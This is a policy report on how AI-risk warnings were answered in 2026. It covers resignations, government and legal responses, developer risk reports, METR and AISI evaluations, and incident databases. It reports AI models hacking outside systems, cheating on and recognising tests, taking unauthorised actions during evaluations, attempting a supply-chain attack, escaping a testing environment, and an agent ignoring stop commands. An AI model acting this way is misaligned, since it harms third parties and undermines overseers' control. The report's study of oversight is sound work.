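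The small estimated effect fits Amodei's argument that one company can do little alone. He expects voluntary steps to work mainly by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in it. But Anthropic decides how long its restraint lasts, and no outsider can hold it to the January date.

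### Leaving as a form of pressure

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Outsiders can't easily check a complaint about culture, but Robinson's deserves attention because the public relies on those safety reports to learn what OpenAI finds in its models. OpenAI executives had also brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a late September New York Times report summarized in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

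On October 8 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees could act on it without waiting for a law or a treaty. Resignations might influence the companies, because those that change their practices to attract staff, as Amodei describes, may also change them to keep staff.

When researchers resign, the companies could lose the people most likely to notice a danger and object to it. Hubinger and Marks could vouch for Coxon's account of opinion inside Anthropic because they still worked there. Whether leaving helps depends partly on how much influence safety-minded employees have while they stay, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

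### How governments replied

No rule required any official to answer these statements. Many did anyway, and their replies differed over who should be responsible.

#### The United States

On the weekend of Amodei's first essay, President Trump said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC7 New York's *AI safety debate intensifies after new warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He later denied downplaying the risks and said AI would do much more good than harm. In a social media post quoted by Pringle, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, but that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

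The administration had used some of its powers. Nolan reported that over the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Officials could act quickly when they chose to, but they had no obligation to explain why they intervened over a model's capabilities and not over the researchers' warnings.

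Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on September 21 that the labs "need to take responsibility for themselves", adding, "They can slow down any time they want to." He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach and said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" against lawsuits over harm they cause. He accused the companies of asking for one while warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world. None of the three steps in Amodei's September essay is a request for such protection.

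Bessent is right that any company can slow its own work, as Anthropic showed two months later, but the July signatories had asked for help because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The companies say they need the government to coordinate a slowdown, while Bessent says they should arrange their own. Liability can make a company more careful through the threat of damages, but it does not oblige anyone to assess or answer a warning, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

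On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", Basu reported, and Amodei called it only "a start". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but not a penalty. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

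Members of Congress reacted strongly but did not pass a law. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, worked on legislation to pause AI development. By late September, a bipartisan bill from April to require safety testing had stalled, along with dozens of others. A House committee chairman expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year. These details come from New York Times reporting summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

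#### The United Kingdom

The day after Coxon resigned, Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD. He asked for a treaty on superintelligence and argued that governments should step in whether the warnings were sincere or "marketing hype". A Cabinet Office spokesperson told City AM that no country could tackle these risks alone and pointed to the work of the UK AI Security Institute, but announced no new measures.

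The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied more directly on September 28. When people in labs say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously," he told Ahmed (2026) in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*. He called testing "clearly insufficient" but said he was more focused on cyberattacks and biological or chemical risks, because concluding that AI poses an existential threat took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic. His reply accepted part of the warning and gave a reason for doubting the rest, which is about what a duty to answer would have required.

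On November 30 Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The committee gives the government a dedicated body for AI, but a prime minister can easily abolish it.

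### A lawsuit that quotes the warnings

On November 12, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, using California's laws against unfair business practices. Their complaint cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

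The suit puts some of these warnings into a legal process that the companies cannot ignore, because a defendant who does not respond to a complaint risks losing by default. If the case goes ahead, a judge must rule on it. But the judge has to decide whether the companies are breaking California law, which is a narrower question than whether frontier AI is too dangerous to build. The companies could win on a legal point without showing that their models are safe.

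The case may also make executives more careful about what they say. If a company's candid public statements help its opponents in court, its lawyers have a reason to advise against making them.

### Channels that require an answer

#### Petitions

People who want a guaranteed reply from a government can use a formal petition. On the UK Parliament's petitions website, the government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. This promise is weaker than a legal duty because it rests on an arrangement between the government and the House of Commons, not a statute. However, the committee can ask ministers for another reply if the first does not address the petition.

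The European citizens' initiative is stronger because EU law governs it. Organizers must collect a million valid signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven member states, for a proposal within the European Commission's powers. Commission officials must then meet the organizers, and the European Parliament holds a public hearing. Within six months the Commission must publish its conclusions and state what action it will take, if any, and why. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2019 that the Commission may decline to propose a law even when an initiative succeeds.

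Coxon's post had 175 million views by late September, but no institution was required to respond. A citizens' initiative with less than 1 percent as many signatures would have obliged the Commission to give reasons. Initiatives are slow, however, because organizers have up to a year to collect signatures and the Commission then has six months to respond. Amodei was worried about what AI agents might be able to do in less time.

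#### Whistleblowing under SB 53

SB 53 created a different channel for people inside the companies. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people in the company with authority to address it.

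Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and on what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share reports with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This comes close to a duty to assess and answer a warning, but the company investigates itself and answers the employee rather than the public. From 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summary information about employees' reports, but does not have to investigate each one.

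The main criticism of California's AI whistleblower protections is that few workers qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside contractors, and it may not cover an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work.

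Coxon's case shows the act's limits. He worked on training models, so he may not have been a covered employee. The act does not protect posts on X, and his warning about a race between companies was probably too general to count as reporting a specific danger. A broader California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but most of what Coxon described was legal.

### What expert statements can show

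Insiders are good witnesses to what they have seen. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models "know when they're being tested" and described this as an ordinary part of working with them. The international scientific reports reached a similar conclusion from published research, so readers do not have to rely on his word. His claim that executives express more fear in private than in public is harder to check.

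Predictions deserve more caution because, although insiders have seen unreleased models, nobody has seen superintelligence, and knowing how a model works does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. Statements also attract people who are already worried, and those who disagree have no reason to sign. More than 1,200 signatures therefore show that concern is common inside the companies, but not what share of employees feel it.

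Forecasters outside the labs have given later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Coxon wrote that developers fear extinction by 2030, about two decades before the panel's dates for a milestone that falls short of superintelligence.

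The panel's median date of 2050 leaves room for superintelligence to arrive much earlier, so it does not refute Hubinger's estimate, but given the panel's dates, the estimate requires strong assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years and considers it the only route to extinction. The total risk then exceeds 10 percent only if superintelligence, once it arrives, has a more than even chance of killing everyone within the same ten years. Hubinger may expect superintelligence sooner, consider it deadlier, or both. The panel also answered before the summer, when Amodei says progress sped up sharply, so its members might give earlier dates now.

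#### The commercial motive

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations, and invite regulation that protects them from smaller rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring its competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already uses.

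The commercial motive to exaggerate AI's dangers is weakest for people who left the companies. Axios reported that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, so his decision would cost him money if the company's value rose. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio was urging people to abandon the companies, which was unlikely to raise their valuations. Companies also have commercial reasons to understate the danger, since frightened voters and customers may demand restrictions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

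Basu reported that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". US securities law requires companies to disclose significant risks, and lawyers tend to list every danger that might later lead to a lawsuit. The warning therefore need not be marketing, and it does not show how likely the executives think a catastrophe is.

Karpf's argument is strongest against the proposed remedies. He points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may end up working for it. Distrusting Amodei's motives is therefore a reason to want binding rules written by someone else, but not a reason to conclude that the danger is invented. Some of the evidence does not depend on the companies' word. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and reported it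 to the police days before OpenAI traced the attack to its models.

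## Risk findings published by AI developers and outside testers

The most detailed warnings about AI models come from the companies that build them. Frontier developers, sometimes with help from outside testers, test new models for dangerous abilities, decide what the results mean and publish a report. These findings can give people time to prepare before anyone is hurt. But usually only the developer has promised to respond to them, under a policy it wrote and can change.

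### From a test result to a public warning

The process starts with a safety framework, the developer's written policy on which findings require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework sets thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to make two years of progress in one.

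Testers then try to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes the usual sequence. Staff run automated tests on several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to answer them. Outside experts probe the model, and trials measure how much it helps people with a difficult task. Anthropic's specialists write up the evidence and collect comments from colleagues. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

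Anthropic publishes its risk findings in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with each major new model and covers its tests, abilities and risks. Periodic risk reports estimate the overall risk from all of Anthropic's models with existing safeguards in place. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between risk reports, its policy requires it to explain how the model changes the last report's analysis.

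Anthropic describes the policy as "voluntary" and has changed its requirements. Earlier versions tied each threshold to a set level of safeguards. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, still requires the company to address whether it has crossed the thresholds, but gives more weight to an overall judgment of risk.

The thresholds have changed too. In the April system card, Anthropic wrote that on a "very literal reading", many models already met its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, because they made the relevant people more productive in general. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in its intended sense, and said it would probably revise the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic had good reason to revise a threshold that ordinary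 models already met, since it could not serve as a warning. But Anthropic itself decided what the old wording meant, whether its model met it and what the new wording should be.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them on its own. Anthropic gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

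Well before the announcement, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check that an early version of the model would not damage internal systems. It held this review, its first of the kind, before letting staff use that version widely on February 24.

Yet the safety framework did not require Anthropic to hold the model back, so the restriction rested on management's judgment. The company wrote in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It dealt with cyberattacks in a separate section of the system card.

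The UK AI Security Institute, known as AISI, also tested the model and found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that involve many steps.

No public body had to respond to the warning, but some officials did. According to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Anthropic brought the model to the Trump administration's attention on April 7. In Congress, the warning helped make a bill to override state AI laws bipartisan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on it. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support the bill. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, followed months of negotiation.

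Under the draft, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to check whether they follow their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks are adequate. The auditors would report to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center has so far tested models only by voluntary arrangement, and the draft would give it $100 million a year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

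Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited in support of the bill an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Congress has not passed the bill.

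The administration acted faster with the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over the summer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had not publicly explained the controls.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra and rated its cybersecurity risk "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No earlier model had reached that level. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, the rating means the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Mathrubhumi also reported that OpenAI delayed public access and added internal containment measures. OpenAI gave the same rating to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

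The version of OpenAI's framework published in April 2025 called for halting further development of any model rated Critical until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI decides whether either condition has been met.

Outside testers also found a large increase in the model's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

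AISI published its results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practice attacks. Both models solved the institute's hardest range unaided in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Mythos Preview did in April. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating for both Astra models.

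None of this obliged a government to act. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but no rule requires a minister to reply to its findings. Its confirmation came almost three months after OpenAI's rating, when OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. For most of that autumn, the safeguards around the first model with a Critical rating depended on OpenAI's own policy.

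### What cyber tests can show

A successful attack in a test is good evidence that a model can carry out the attack, at least under the conditions of the test. The conditions in the December tests favored the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's ranges have generally lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and they have not penalized models for setting off alerts. The results do not show that a criminal using the public version could break into a well-defended company. They do suggest that cost would not be much of an obstacle for an attacker who got around the safeguards.

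A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes which tasks AI agents can solve. Models may also recognize a test and hold back. High scores also need checking, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests. The company then had to rely more on performance trends and staff reports, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It also found mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. Its conclusion that "risk remains low" was therefore partly an expert opinion.

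How much time a developer gains by holding a model back depends on its competitors, so even an accurate test of the model cannot show it. AISI estimated in 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match Mythos Preview's more recent jump on the same schedule.

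Testing can itself cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident and later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets victims through software or suppliers they trust.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

Testers can see whether a model broke into the target system in a simulated attack, but they have a much harder time establishing that it has no hidden tendency to work against its developer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. It has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusion while criticizing the reasoning behind it.

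METR (2026) agreed in May with Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR faulted for its small sample, broad questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the work. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report and prepared a second review that anticipated the changes.

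Anthropic's August risk report made a more difficult argument, that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind was very unlikely. Anthropic also listed reasons the argument might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believed. It had its own AI, Claude, review the assessment and included that review in the report.

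Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

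The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A deeper investigation might have reassured them or worried them more. Their reasoning still matters for later models. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model.

No one was required to respond to the review. Anthropic could have ignored it without breaking a law, and no public agency had to decide whether the criticism was right.

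### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous models faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards, so Anthropic has a threshold for this ability. In April the company reported that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI assistance and concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

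In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

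METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data on models, computing power and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

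METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on an index that combines benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

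METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. That is close enough to two that the true figure could easily be above or below it.

The same day, METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

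On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Either an observed or an expected speed-up meets the threshold, so Anthropic could say it had met it without accepting that its July models had already done so.

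The filing went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff check whether investors are getting the information they need. They do not judge whether AI research is moving too fast, and no other agency had to take up that question. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which Congress can do but is not required to do.

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced the delay in pretraining its next model. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. It is unclear how much the threshold contributed to the delay.

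### What outside testers may publish

METR could challenge Anthropic's wording because Anthropic had let it see the private report. Companies grant this access by agreement, and the terms determine how much the public learns.

| Engagement | What the testers could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing. |
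| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Unpublished data and staff interviews | Any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what an employee can see | Narrow redactions only, with no veto over publication |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Material within a scope that each assessor agrees with OpenAI | Confidential information. OpenAI can also request delays. |

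Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the embedded team of six METR staff. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators could examine that material and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR. OpenAI described its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) and chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

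Access of this kind has exposed weaknesses that no one could have discovered by reading the companies' public documents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI in October and also found new vulnerabilities.

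Redactions can still leave the public with a conclusion but little of the evidence for it. In the November assessment, METR could state its main findings freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research at one company could help its rivals do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

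Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks some METR staff could not meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

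METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. It also publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, which counts in its favor. But Gyges is right about authority. Unlike the bank supervisors in Karpf's comparison, METR can do its assessments only because Anthropic agreed to them.

### What the law adds

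California and the European Union have both turned part of this voluntary practice into formal obligations. Most of them fall on the developer.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from models used inside the company. Developers may choose their own thresholds and change them later, but if a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaking a framework that is in force, up to $1 million per violation.

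When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve this purpose. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

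A warning published at a model's public release can come too late if employees already use the model. Anthropic's staff used versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks before its system card came out. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

A European code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a model report, usually by the time they put a model on the EU market. They must explain how they assessed and reduced the risks and why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They should send the report without redactions unless national security law requires them, so the AI Office can see material that the public cannot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and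 Meta refused.

| Document | What the recipient must do | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report under SB 53 | The developer publishes these on its website, and no agency has to assess them. | The attorney general may sue over violations. |
| Summary of internal-use risk under SB 53 | Cal OES "shall establish a mechanism" for confidential submission and must restrict access to the summaries. | Cal OES "may transmit" summaries to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. |
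| Model report under the EU code | The AI Office must "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether the code is achieving its objectives. | The AI Office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. The Commission may demand information, evaluate the model, request changes or impose fines. |

Cal OES must be able to receive the summaries and keep them secret, but the California act does not expressly require the office to read them. It does require the office to review developers' incident reports. The EU's AI Office has far stronger powers, but its duty concerns the code as a whole. The AI Office has a deadline for evaluating a qualified alert, but neither the code nor the EU AI Act sets one for evaluating a particular model report or requires the office to reply to the developer.

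The laws also don't cover some of the thresholds that developers set for themselves. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators, which covers large-scale harm such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 defines such harm similarly. A general acceleration of AI research may greatly increase danger in the long run, but it is not an incident of that kind. California therefore probably had no duty to respond when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its acceleration threshold.

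Of three state laws on frontier AI, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. The Great American AI Act would extend such audits nationwide, but it would also override state rules that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

### Who should judge the results

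The best argument for self-imposed thresholds is that developers can act quickly. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview within six weeks of starting to use it widely, while Congress has yet to pass a law in response. A developer can see the results first, has the experts to interpret them and can change its plans the same day. If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, they might be obsolete by the time it took effect, as happened with many of Anthropic's own tests. A company can also do more than its policy requires, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

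A company with that much freedom can also do less. Anthropic had a stake in the answer when it judged whether its research had sped up twofold, because crossing that threshold could bring demands to slow down while it was preparing to sell shares. This doesn't mean it acted in bad faith, and it shared the less reassuring private version with METR knowing that METR might disagree. But without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". Honest developers also make mistakes, and an outside reviewer is well placed to catch errors like the missing answer in Anthropic's survey.

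Outside review would not have to delay an emergency decision, because the developer could restrict a model at once and an auditor could examine the evidence afterward. An auditor's approval might matter more when a developer wants to release a model or relax a safeguard, because the developer then gains from a quick decision while other people bear much of the risk.

Choosing a standard for the auditor to apply is harder. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verification. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. On this view, an auditor could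 check whether a developer had followed its framework but would struggle to certify that the framework was adequate, which the federal draft would require.

Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But Anthropic's redactions in November covered most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on a question that affects the whole industry. A regulator with a right to see that evidence could at least check METR's conclusion while researchers work out what an adequate framework would contain.

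## Incident reporting rules and public incident databases

Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, so they are harder to dismiss as speculation than system cards and risk reports, which mostly describe what a model could do. Public databases collect news stories about AI failures, but nobody has to respond to them. New laws require developers to report the most serious incidents to government offices. In three American states, officials must review those reports, but the public has no right to see them.

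*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, although writers on AI governance generally supported incident reporting. Definitions explain much of the difference between the databases and largely determine which events the laws cover.

### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and the database's *About* page encourages people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway. An editor decides whether the report describes a new incident, which gets its own number, or belongs with an existing one. The page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors come next, with 156.

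*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Editors had added 148 incidents since the start of May and 109 in the three months before that. Many incidents have several reports. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gave the total number of reports in May at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

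Most new entries have little to do with the dangers that frontier developers test for. Of the 148 incidents, 27 were scams and impersonations, 25 were political influence operations, and 19 were errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records. Only 11 concerned AI agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop.

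Atherton warns readers not to treat these groups as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backward through the local press. An incident can also enter the database long after it happened. A 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland, allegedly based on a facial recognition lead, received its incident number in 2026.

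### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label.

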